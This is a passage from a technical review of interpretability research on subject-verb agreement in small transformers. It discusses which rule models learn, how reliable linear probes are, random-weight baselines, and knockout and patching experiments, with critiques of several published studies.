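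They also trained ten models at each of five depths, from two to ten layers, and counted how many eventually passed 80 per cent. Models of intermediate depth succeeded most often, and the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. This complicates research on toy transformers, which mostly have one or two layers, although shallow models can pass such a test when the language is simple and the word statistics are favourable, as Hobbs and McCoy's two-layer models did.

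Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, proposed instead that the training objective explained the earlier failures. Petty and Frank had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which trains the model to predict only the words of its output. Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which predict every word, including those of the input sentence. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks. Only language modelling gave high accuracy on the disambiguating sentences in all five tasks. On tense reinflection, though, its accuracy averaged only about 75 per cent over five seeds, with some seeds at 100 per cent and others well below.

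The two explanations are compatible, and each has some support. On question formation, Ahuja and colleagues trained models with other objectives for as long as the language models and varied their depth and width. None matched the language models' 76 per cent, so longer training alone doesn't explain that score. But on tense reinflection, their sequence-to-sequence models scored almost as well as the language models, so the choice of objective can't explain the low scores that Murty and colleagues attribute to stopping early.

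Why would predicting every word favour the more complicated-looking rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it is the simpler one once the model has to account for whole sentences. They wrote two grammars for the same agreement data, one that follows the structure of the sentence and one in which every verb agrees with the most recent noun. For a set of 120 sentence types, some with relative clauses, the structural grammar needs 38 rules and the other needs 63. They scored each grammar by how short it is and how well it fits the data:

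$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(D \mid G) + \log p(G) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $G$ is the grammar, $D$ is the data, and $p(G)$ is larger for shorter grammars. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for both, the structural grammar scored $-1006$ and the nearest-noun grammar $-1235$, so the structural one is the better explanation. With only 12 sentence types, a grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored higher than both.

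Transformers trained on these data behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 sentence types got close to 100 per cent of the main verbs right in the disambiguating sentences, while those trained on 12 types got close to 50 per cent, although both training sets contained 50,000 sentences. Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a correlation and did not test whether the models contain anything like either grammar.

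### A rule the test had missed

Ahuja and colleagues were suspicious of the sequence-to-sequence models' high scores on tense reinflection, and they found a flaw in the test set that researchers had been using since 2020. The first noun in every sentence is the subject of the main verb, so a model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun scores 100 per cent. The test does separate AGREE-SUBJECT from AGREE-RECENT, as McCoy and colleagues designed it to. Their recurrent networks scored close to zero, so the first-noun shortcut didn't affect their conclusions and became a problem only when models began to score well.

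Ahuja and colleagues looked inside the models for signs of the shortcut. They used a measure from Murty and colleagues to estimate how closely a transformer's computation on a sentence resembles that of a tree-shaped network. The estimate rose during training in the language models but stayed low in the sequence-to-sequence models. A linear probe could also identify categories such as "singular noun" in the final layer of the language model with 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for the sequence-to-sequence model. Both results suggest that the two kinds of model reached similar scores in different ways, though neither shows directly that the sequence-to-sequence models made the verb agree with the first noun.

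The question can be settled with a better behavioural test, which checks every verb in a sentence. In "the zebras that the yak comforts swim", making every verb agree with the first noun gives the right form of "swim" but the wrong form of "comforts". Ahuja and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models trained on 120 sentence types got every verb in a sentence right. Always agreeing with the first noun would score 33 per cent on this measure, and the models did substantially better.

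The flaw affects other results based on the same test set. Murty and colleagues report accuracy on the main verb only, so in some runs the late improvement on tense reinflection might be a switch from agreeing with the most recent noun to agreeing with the first. Their measure of tree-like computation was highest at the most successful depth, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. Their results on question formation don't have this problem, because that task requires a choice between auxiliary verbs, not nouns.

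### The same data, different seeds

Averages like 75 or 80 per cent could mean that every model is right most of the time, or that most models are always right and the others always wrong. McCoy and colleagues had already found that accuracy on question formation for one type of network ranged from 17 to 90 per cent between runs that differed only in the seed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this variation systematically by training transformers with 50 seeds on each of many versions of the data.

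The instability of each run was measured by testing the model every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in accuracy on the disambiguating sentences between consecutive tests. On question formation, every stable run ended at either 100 or 0 per cent, meaning that it applied one rule to all the disambiguating sentences. Runs with scores in between were still fluctuating, some until the end of training. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was perfect and stable throughout, so it would not have revealed the instability.

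The training data determined how likely each outcome was. Qin and colleagues distinguish sentences in which a relative clause interrupts the subject and its verb ("the keys that unlock the cabinets are here") from uninterrupted ones. In the question task, the experimenter can have the model simply copy interrupted sentences, which exposes it to them without revealing the answer. None of the 50 seeds learned the structural rule when no copied sentences were interrupted, but most did when all were.

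Replacing 1 per cent of the interrupted sentences with uninterrupted ones markedly reduced the chance that a model would learn the structural rule. When 99 per cent of the copied sentences were uninterrupted, models consistently followed the word-order rule, but when all of them were uninterrupted, models learned neither rule and guessed.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered, separately from the mixture. Models trained on fewer than five different structures among the copied sentences memorised them and couldn't apply a rule to unfamiliar ones. Those trained on 50 or more reliably learned the structural rule. Training was unstable between those numbers. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' contrast between 12 and 120 sentence types. Hobbs and McCoy later found a similar pattern for word pairings, where too little variety also led to memorisation.

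Qin and colleagues confirm that the structural rule can appear long after accuracy on ordinary sentences has reached its ceiling, but they explain the delay differently. They attribute it to training data that favour a mix of the two rules, whereas models trained on uniform data pick up a rule without a long transition. They also show that the training objective can't be the whole explanation, since all their models were language models and changing the data alone reversed the result.

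They found similar effects on tense reinflection. When 5 per cent of the training sentences were interrupted, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase. When the share rose to 50 per cent, most seeds succeeded. But this experiment uses the 2020 test set and counts only main verbs, so a shift towards agreeing with the first noun would produce the same improvement. There is therefore stronger evidence for questions than for agreement that the training data determine whether a model learns a shortcut or the structural rule.

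### What a description of the mechanism describes

Suppose two researchers each train a two-layer model on Hobbs and McCoy's templates, one with $\alpha = 0$ and the other with $\alpha = 1.4$. The vocabulary and sentence patterns are the same, and both models get nearly all ordinary test sentences right. If the researchers then trace how each model chooses its verb, they may both describe their model correctly and still disagree, because the models follow different rules. Each would have described the rule that one set of word frequencies led to, not how small transformers in general handle agreement, and a different seed or more training steps might have changed that rule.

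One model can also contain the parts for two rules. Ahuja and colleagues showed this by pruning attention heads, switching some off while leaving all the other weights unchanged. They took a question-formation model partway through training, when it followed the structural rule in only 30 per cent of the disambiguating sentences. Keeping one selection of its 48 heads produced a network that always followed the structural rule, and keeping another produced one that never did. They could still find both kinds of network at the end of training, when the full model mostly followed the structural rule. Tense reinflection and a simpler agreement task gave similar results.

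The method needs a control, because a search through so many combinations of heads might find a subnetwork for any behaviour the experimenter chooses. The same search failed in networks with random weights, which suggests that training produced the two subnetworks. They also depended on the ambiguity of the data. After Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 disambiguating sentences to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a subnetwork for the word-order rule, even with 128 different search settings.

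The choice of sentences therefore matters both in training and in the search for a circuit. A researcher who searches for the important heads using only sentences on which the rules give the same answer can't tell which rule those heads carry out. If the search uses only sentences that require the structural rule, it may find a set of heads that follows that rule perfectly even though the whole model mostly doesn't follow it.

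The first step with a toy model of agreement is to test which rule its outputs follow, using sentences where AGREE-SUBJECT predicts a different verb form from the nearest-noun, first-noun and fixed-position rules. A useful second check is to retrain the model on slightly different data. If adding a few sentences with attractors that differ in number from the subject changes which heads matter, the original circuit was a product of the ambiguity in the training set, and presenting it as the way a transformer computes agreement would be a mistake.

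## What it takes to say that a model represents number

A toy model that chooses the right verb even where the shortcuts fail must use information about the subject's number. Researchers usually rely on a linear probe to support the further claim that the model represents number. A successful probe is weak evidence for this in a toy agreement model, because linear probes almost always succeed there, and at some positions they succeed before the model has computed anything.

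### What a linear probe measures

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many sentences and save the vector $h$ at a chosen position and layer. They label each vector with the subject's true number and fit a classifier to these pairs without changing the model's own weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b) .$$

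For a variable with only two values, the probe needs only one direction $w$ and one threshold. It outputs "plural" if $w \cdot h + b > 0$ and "singular" otherwise.

If the probe is right for 99 per cent of held-out sentences, then a linear classifier can recover the subject's number from the vectors at this position and layer, for sentences like those tested. The score doesn't show that the model computed the number or that its later layers use it.

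A low probe score is also weak evidence that a model doesn't represent number. Suppose a model stored "plural" as two coordinates with the same sign and "singular" as two with opposite signs. The activations would encode number, but no linear probe could separate the two cases. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that what a successful probe shows is less obvious than researchers often assume.

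### Reading number at the subject and at the verb

Before training, each of the 80 noun forms in Hobbs and McCoy's language has a random embedding $e_v$ of 256 numbers. Eighty random vectors of that length are almost certainly linearly independent, so the equations

$$w \cdot e_v = y_v , \qquad v = 1, \dots, 80$$

have a solution for every possible choice of labels $y_v = \pm 1$. One choice gives all plural nouns $+1$ and all singular nouns $-1$. A linear probe at the subject noun can therefore reach 100 per cent in a model with no training and no layers. It could do just as well if the labels recorded whether each word has an even number of letters.

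Testing the probe on new nouns reveals the problem, but testing it on new sentences doesn't, because they contain the same nouns. If the experimenter fits the probe on 30 of the 40 nouns and tests it on the other ten, it will be right about 50 per cent of the time with random embeddings. A high score on the ten would show that training had given the embeddings of plural nouns something in common, since nothing in the input marks a noun as plural. But this would still be a fact about the embeddings, and a noun's embedding is the same whether or not the noun is the subject.

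Information about the subject's number has to reach the verb from another position. In the hand-built model from earlier, the verb token starts with the same vector in every sentence of a given length, so no probe can do better than 50 per cent there before the attention layer. After that layer, the signal is $+0.985$ for "the keys to the cabinet" and $-0.985$ for "the key to the cabinets", and a probe can read it without error.

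In models without a separate verb token, the prediction comes from the last word's position, where that word's number is readable from the start. The experimenter must therefore vary the numbers of the subject and the attractor independently, or a probe meant to read the subject's number may read the attractor's instead.

Even success at the verb token doesn't prove that training created the route from the subject. Take an untrained one-layer model whose random weights happen to give the subject's position 0.17 of the verb token's attention and the attractor's position 0.16. If the head's matrices preserve enough dimensions, a probe can find a direction along which each plural noun counts as $+1$, each singular noun as $-1$ and every other word as 0. Along that direction, the head's output is

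$$0.17\,s + 0.16\,a ,$$

where $s$ and $a$ are again the numbers of the subject and the attractor. The sum always has the same sign as $s$, so the probe could read the subject's number perfectly from a network that has learned nothing. If the two weights were swapped, the probe could still get three of the four combinations right.

### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang devised a check for probes that memorise words. In their control task, each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

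They probed ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model from 2018, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. These are some of their results, in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
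| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear and MLP probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the MLP learns random tags almost as well. Probe accuracy on the second layer is only 0.3 points higher than on the untrained network, but the gap in selectivity is larger, which suggests that a probe on the trained layer depends less on recognising individual words.

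The MLP probe often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe was powerful enough to combine signs of plurality with signs of being a name. If so, it built a category that the model's vectors did not contain in that form.

For a toy agreement model, the control task would randomly label each of the 80 noun forms "singular" or "plural". A linear probe at the subject noun would score 100 per cent on both the real and the random labels. Its selectivity would therefore be zero, which is correct because the result is uninformative.

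At the verb token, selectivity depends on what the attention head copies. If it copies only number, the probe can do no better on the random labels than guess the more common label for singular nouns and the more common label for plural nouns. Its accuracy on those labels is then about 56 per cent on average, which gives a selectivity of about 44 points. If the head copies the whole embedding, the probe can learn the random labels too, and selectivity falls to zero even though the subject's number is present. Copying more than number can help Hobbs and McCoy's models, because they must also predict which verb comes next. Low selectivity at the verb is therefore not evidence that number is missing.

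After its own probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that the probe alone produced such a score, since the model's vectors may also contribute. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task rewards pure memorisation, because a word's random tag never changes, while the real tag of a word like "love" can be noun or verb depending on context. This objection is weaker in a toy language, where each noun form has one fixed number and the real labels are as easy to memorise as the random ones.

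Researchers can also run the same analysis on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

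In their own version of the dead salmon fMRI study, they gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its internal vectors correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with, because random layers preserve much information about the input words.

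They then compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. If $k$ of $B$ random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1} .$$

All layers of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. Méloux and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings, and what matters is how much the trained layers add.

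They also describe a more specific baseline, which keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. In Pythia-160m, a small pretrained language model, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the places' coordinates. A probe applied after the random layers still explained about 38 per cent.

For an agreement model, this baseline would show whether training had improved how the model passes information from subject to verb, as opposed to the nouns' embeddings. Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and for a toy model they take almost no compute.

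It also helps to test the probe out of distribution, for example by fitting it on sentences with one attractor and testing it on sentences with three. This makes it easier to detect a probe that relies on the number of the most recent noun or of the majority of nouns. In the agreement experiment of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, a probe for the subject's number stayed at 99 per cent or above on such data, while a probe for the count of attractors did far worse than guessing the average. But the paper doesn't specify the token position of the number probe, and the same score means much less at the subject noun than at the verb.

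### Information, use and the possibility of error

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common usage in which a very accurate classifier is enough to say that a set of units represents a feature. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding requires more in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). For a model to represent a property, its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

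The hand-built model shows that a vector can contain information the model barely uses. After "the keys to the cabinet", a probe at "cabinet" can read the attractor's number perfectly, but that number has a weight of only 0.002 in the choice of verb. We know this because we chose the weights, but in a trained model an experimenter has to alter the vectors to find out how much the attractor's number affects the verb.

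The third condition distinguishes the subject noun's starting vector from the vector at the verb token. The starting vector for "keys" is the same in every sentence, so it can't encode number correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another. At most, training could give a rare noun a vector that encodes the wrong number in every sentence. The vector at the verb token differs between sentences and can encode "singular" when the subject is plural.

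According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding includes the third condition, that error must be possible, because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper rejects this condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

The word "information" also causes difficulty, because it has two senses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is the case only if it is the case. A state that carried the information "the subject is plural" could then never be wrong. Probing relies on a weaker, statistical sense, in which a state can accompany plural subjects 99 per cent of the time and be wrong in the remaining cases. Whether or not the third condition is a good definition,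 it draws attention to those errors, which are easy to miss in an average accuracy of 99 per cent.

### Number that follows from the data or the task

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to exclude findings that are true but trivial. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute from the network's internal state a simplified description of whatever produced the data. They call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute that description from the input, and "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output. They treat causal use as a separate condition.

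In Hobbs and McCoy's four templates, the subject's number isn't learned in this sense. Let $n_j$ be $+1$ if position $j$ holds a plural noun, $-1$ if it holds a singular noun and 0 otherwise. The sign of

$$2 n_2 + n_5$$

is always the subject's number, because position 2 contains "the" whenever the subject is in position 5. This is a linear function of the input (a record of which word is in which position), so a linear probe that finds the same number inside the model has found something that was just as easy to read beforehand.

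Adding adjectives changes this. A linear function of the input adds up contributions that each depend only on a word and its position, so it can get at most three of the four cases with "old" right, like the single attention head earlier. If a linear probe at the verb token gets all four right, the model's layers have made the subject's number easier to read than it was in the input.

The "emergent" condition is impossible to meet in an agreement task. Let $h$ be the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding, and let $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ be the unembedding's vectors for the two verbs. The model prefers "are" when

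$$(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot h > 0 .$$

The model's output layer chooses between the singular and plural verb by comparing two linear functions of the final hidden state, so it is already a linear probe for number. If the model chooses the right verb 99 per cent of the time, a probe of that state with 99 per cent accuracy must exist, and finding it adds nothing to the behavioural result. Li and colleagues give a similar example, noting that it is uninteresting to find information about sentiment in the internal state of a network whose task is to measure the sentiment of a text.

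A probe at an earlier layer or a different position can be more informative. After "the keys to", the next word in the toy language is "the" whatever the subject's number, so predicting it doesn't require the model to encode number at "to". A transformer might not encode number there for later use either, since the verb position can attend directly to "keys".

### When the model picks the wrong verb

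If a model chooses the singular verb after a plural subject and three singular attractors, its internal state may encode the wrong number, or the state may be right and the readout faulty.

The hand-built model makes the first kind of error if the subject's attention score is 1 instead of 6. Since $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the sentence has 12 tokens, the signal is

$$\frac{2.72 - 3}{2.72 + 11} \approx -0.02 .$$

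The vector at the verb token encodes "singular", and the model reads it correctly.

For the second kind, the score stays at 6, so the signal is about $+0.97$. A second head now copies the number of the most recent noun, $-1$, into a separate coordinate, which the readout weights by 1.2. The total is $0.97 - 1.2 = -0.23$, so the model again chooses the singular verb. This time, a probe can read the subject's correct number at the verb token.

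A probe can tell these two models apart, but interpreting its result takes care. In the second model, the probe reads the first head's coordinate because that is the best predictor of the subject's number. Someone could reply that the model's real representation of number is the weighted sum, which gives the wrong number. Deciding whether the model misrepresents number therefore requires knowing which quantities it uses. The result also depends on the layer. Just before the output, the model's own readout always gives the wrong number when the model chooses the wrong verb, so every error looks like a misrepresentation there.

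Harding had worked on this question in a recurrent network five years before proposing the three conditions. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied the LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on agreement. They trained probes to predict the main verb's number from the LSTM's internal vectors, then compared sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability with sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. Probes on the second layer's memory cell, which carries information from word to word, averaged 91 per cent accuracy on the sentences the LSTM got right and 65 per cent on those it got wrong.

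They then trained a separate probe for each word position, using sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb three words after that. When the LSTM later chose the right verb, the attractor lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly. When it chose the wrong verb, accuracy fell below 50 per cent after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues describe this as a loss of information about number, but a score clearly below chance would mean that the state tended to encode the opposite number, which would be misrepresentation in Harding's sense.

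In sentences where the LSTM got the agreement wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject, before the attractor appeared. "Under the Hood" concluded that an important part of the problem was how the LSTM first encoded the subject. Another possible reason is the choice of sentences, which came from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues, who found that many of their networks' errors had little to do with structure. Nouns with an unclear number would lower the probe's accuracy from the start.

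To test whether the encoding mattered, they paused the LSTM after the subject, shifted its vectors slightly towards what the probe classified as the correct number, and let it continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first increase is three more correct answers, from 32 to 35. The second is more reliable, with 18 more correct answers out of 369. Most of the errors remained, either because the shift was too small or because they had other causes.

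These results don't transfer directly to transformers. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number forward through every word, and an attractor can overwrite it on the way. In the transformers described here, an attractor that follows the subject can't change the vector at the subject noun, because no position attends to later ones. Any error the attractor causes has to arise later, usually when the verb position collects information or when the model reads out the result.

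To locate it, an experimenter can compare probe readings at the verb token, layer by layer, between sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. A model with 99.4 per cent accuracy makes about 600 errors in 100,000 generated sentences, which is plenty for this comparison. The two groups should have the same combinations of singular and plural nouns. Otherwise the probe readings may differ only because the attractors differ.

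## Whether the model uses the number that can be read from it

To find out whether a model uses an encoded variable, an experimenter has to change the encoding and check whether the output changes. If the vector at the verb token encodes "plural" and the model relies on it, then changing that part of the vector to encode "singular" should change the model's prediction from "are" to "is". Researchers mostly use three interventions, which support different conclusions and fail in different ways.

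### Removing a direction, cutting a link, replacing a vector

The most direct follow-up to a probe is to remove the directions that it reads. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The matrix $P = UU^\top$ then projects any vector onto them, and the experimenter replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - Ph .$$

For a probe with a single unit direction $w$, removing that direction from the hidden vector $h$ gives $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$. The probe then gives the same answer for every sentence. If the model's accuracy falls, it may have needed something in the removed subspace, or it may be failing because it has never had to process such vectors. Experimenters therefore compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

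A model may use a variable even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy. In the hand-built model with one head, a probe can read the grammatical number of "keys" at that word's position even after the attention layer. Removing it there changes nothing, because no later layer reads from that position. Removing it before the attention layer changes the signal at the verb token from $+0.985$ to $-0.002$, and the model answers "singular".

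Duplicate encodings cause a similar problem. Suppose the vector at the verb token contains the subject's number twice, as $(s, s)$, and the output layer reads only the first copy. A probe that reads the second copy is always right, but removing the direction it uses does not change the model's answers.

Attention knockout, familiar from the hand-built model, cuts the link from position $i$ to position $j$ by setting the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax. The other weights grow to fill the gap:

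$$A'_{il} = \frac{A_{il}}{1 - A_{ij}} \qquad (l \neq j).$$

A score of 0 would leave the link in place and, in the hand-built model, give "keys" the same weight as every other token. If accuracy falls to chance after the cut, the direct link in that layer was necessary, but the experimenter doesn't learn what information passed along it. The cut can also produce an unusual mixture at the receiving position. In the hand-built model, it multiplies the remaining weights by about 82.

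Activation patching tests sufficiency. The experimenter runs the model on a clean sentence, such as "the keys to the cabinet", and on a corrupted one, such as "the key to the cabinet". In the corrupted run, they replace one internal vector with the corresponding vector from the clean run. If $\Delta$ is the score of the plural verb minus that of the singular verb, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

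A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect. A recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, so this one vector is enough to determine the answer when everything else comes from the corrupted run. Other vectors might do equally well, and replacing a whole vector doesn't show which part of it mattered.

### Bracket strings

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, by Aryan Sharma, Cutter Dawes and Shivam Raval, uses all three interventions. Their main experiments use strings in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, the "stack top". The depth is the number of brackets still open. In "([{}])", the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

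The models have two layers with one attention head each. In the four harder versions of the task, they have vectors of 64 numbers and must handle 20 to 40 types of bracket, nested up to 18 deep. In all four versions, they chose the right closing bracket more than 99.8 per cent of the time when its partner was at least ten positions back.

Sharma and colleagues trained linear probes for the depth and for the distance between brackets in the string's syntax tree. In the harder versions, the depth probe had an $R^2$ of 0.71 to 0.89. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.) Removing the depth direction didn't reduce accuracy at all. For distance, they removed subspaces of increasing size from the easier base model and compared them with random subspaces. The last row also includes the harder versions. Average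 losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dimensions removed | Aligned with the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |
| 64 | 93.1 | 95.9 |

Up to eight dimensions, the probe's directions are clearly less important to the model than random ones. In the last row, removing 64 independent directions from a vector of 64 numbers leaves nothing, whichever directions they are, so the gap of 2.8 points can't be evidence about distance, although Sharma and colleagues treat it as such. Distance is also a poor example of a decodable variable. In the base model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and its $R^2$ was $-0.17$ even on ordinary test strings.

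Cutting a single attention link had a much larger effect. In the second layer, the position that must predict a closing bracket gives at least 98 per cent of its attention to the stack top. Cutting this link reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The random link is a weak control because the other links receive almost no attention.

The accuracy that remains after the cut is better evidence. Subtracting the reported losses from the original accuracies leaves about 4.6 per cent with 20 bracket types, 3.3 per cent with 30, and 2.2 and 2.7 per cent in the two versions with 40. Random guessing would give 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent respectively. The cut therefore seems to remove the information about which bracket is open and leave the rest of the prediction intact.

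### Why the inert directions may matter after all

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses the contrast between these results as its main evidence that a model can encode a variable without using it. Another test in the paper complicates this conclusion. Sharma and colleagues traced the probes' directions through the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and removed the resulting components from the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions.

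The same directions can have no effect in one test and be important in another if the tests act at different stages of the computation. The probes read the output of the second (and last) layer, after all attention has taken place, so removing a direction there can only affect what the output layer reads.

In the hand-built two-layer model, the first layer marks "dancers" in "by the dancers the singer" as part of a prepositional phrase, and the second layer uses that mark to attend to "singer". Removing the marks after the second layer has no effect, but if they are removed before it, both nouns get an attention weight of about 0.50, the signal is zero, and the model can do no better than chance.

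The paper reports no comparison with random directions for the query and key test. Removing eight random dimensions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 48.5 points, so removing eight dimensions from the queries and keys might also lower accuracy, whatever those dimensions encode.

The stack-top results provide a check on the removal method. A probe on the residual stream identified the type of the stack-top bracket with 100 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than cutting the attention link. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream, but the bracket type must be in the residual stream when the model predicts a closing bracket, because the output layer reads nothing else. The removal must therefore have left enough of that information behind, or taken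 place where the model no longer used it. Either could also explain the null results for depth and distance.

The depth result also depends on the choice of measure. Depth determines whether the string can end and whether another bracket can open, but the accuracy measure only covers the choice of closing bracket. A model could use depth to predict the end of the string or an opening bracket, and the measure would not show it.

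*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports the opposite result for counter languages, formal languages that a machine can recognise by counting. Removing the main direction of a stack-depth probe reduced accuracy to nearly zero, which makes sense if the count determines the right prediction. But removing only two random dimensions lowered the bracket models' accuracy by about 20 points on average, so even a drop this large needs a random control before it can be treated as evidence about depth.

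### The agreement pilot

Sharma and colleagues then trained the same kind of model, with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 64 numbers, on subject-verb agreement. Each sentence has one subject, zero to three prepositional phrases whose nouns are randomly singular or plural, and a verb token at the end. All four training runs, with different seeds, reached the accuracy of over 99 per cent reported earlier. Sharma and colleagues say that all three findings from the bracket models recur, but the evidence is strong for the attention link and weaker for the other two.

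The paper's first finding, that the model encodes variables it doesn't need, is based only on probes. The probe for the subject's number still worked on out-of-distribution sentences, but the probe for the number of attractors failed on them. The paper reports no experiment that removes either variable from the agreement models, so there is no evidence about whether the models need them.

The attractor probe's $R^2$ of $-12.3$ on those sentences may also mean less than it seems to, because a probe that works on in-distribution sentences but doesn't extrapolate can get a similar score. If the out-of-distribution sentences had four or five attractors, equally often, the variance of the count would be only 0.25. A probe that always predicted three would then have a mean squared error of 2.5 and an $R^2$ of $1 - 2.5/0.25 = -9$.

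To do this task, the model must use the subject's number somewhere. The output layer separates the two verbs' scores along the direction $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, so removing that direction from the final vector gives both verbs the same score in every sentence. A variable that doesn't affect the answer, such as the number of attractors, is more likely to be encoded but unused. So far, the claim that models encode variables they don't use has more support in the bracket models than in the agreement models.

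Cutting the second layer's link from the verb token to the subject left accuracy at chance in three of the four runs. This knockout result is the pilot's best causal evidence, and it matches the earlier arithmetic for a verb token that receives no information about the subject.

In the fourth run, the same cut wasn't enough, because some of the information travelled through the first layer. Accuracy collapsed only when Sharma and colleagues cut the link in both layers. If each layer adds the subject's number $s$ to the vector at the verb token, the total is $2s$. Cutting either link leaves $s$, which has the same sign, so neither link is necessary on its own, but the model needs at least one of them.

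The bracket models show similar variation. Most of the further seeds produced the same mechanism, but one run reached comparable accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second.

### Patching results that the design guarantees

In the agreement models, Sharma and colleagues found a recovery of 0.000 when they patched the verb token's embedding and 1.000 when they patched its vector after the second layer's attention. They interpret this as showing that the computation happens in that attention layer. However, neither recovery value depends on what the model has learned.

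They acknowledge this for the recovery of 1.000, which they call an "architectural identity". After the last attention layer, the output at the verb token depends only on the vector at that position, so replacing the whole vector with the clean one must reproduce the clean output, even in an untrained model.

The recovery of 0.000 is just as certain, because the clean and corrupted sentences have the same verb token in the same position. The verb's starting vector is therefore identical in both, and patching it changes nothing.

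A patch between the two layers would help show where the verb token gets its information about the subject. If recovery there is 0, the first layer has brought nothing useful about the subject to the verb token. If it is between 0 and 1, both layers contribute, as the knockouts suggest for the fourth run. The paper does report this measurement for the bracket models. Their recovery was still about 0 after the first layer, which, together with the knockout, is good evidence that the retrieval happens in the second layer's attention.

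### Equal accuracy and a fixed subject position

Equal accuracy at every number of attractors doesn't exclude a positional shortcut if the subject is always in the same position, and Sharma and colleagues don't say whether it is. The knockout doesn't exclude one either, because cutting the link to the subject does equal harm to a head that finds the subject by its structural role and one that always attends to the second token. To distinguish the two, the experimenter must test sentences with a phrase before the subject and check where the attention goes as well as the verb form. If the model never saw such sentences in training, failing on them would show only that its rule doesn't extend to them. To find out whether the architecture can learn the more general rule, the experimenter would have to train it on sentences both with and without a phrase before the subject.

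### What information passes along a link

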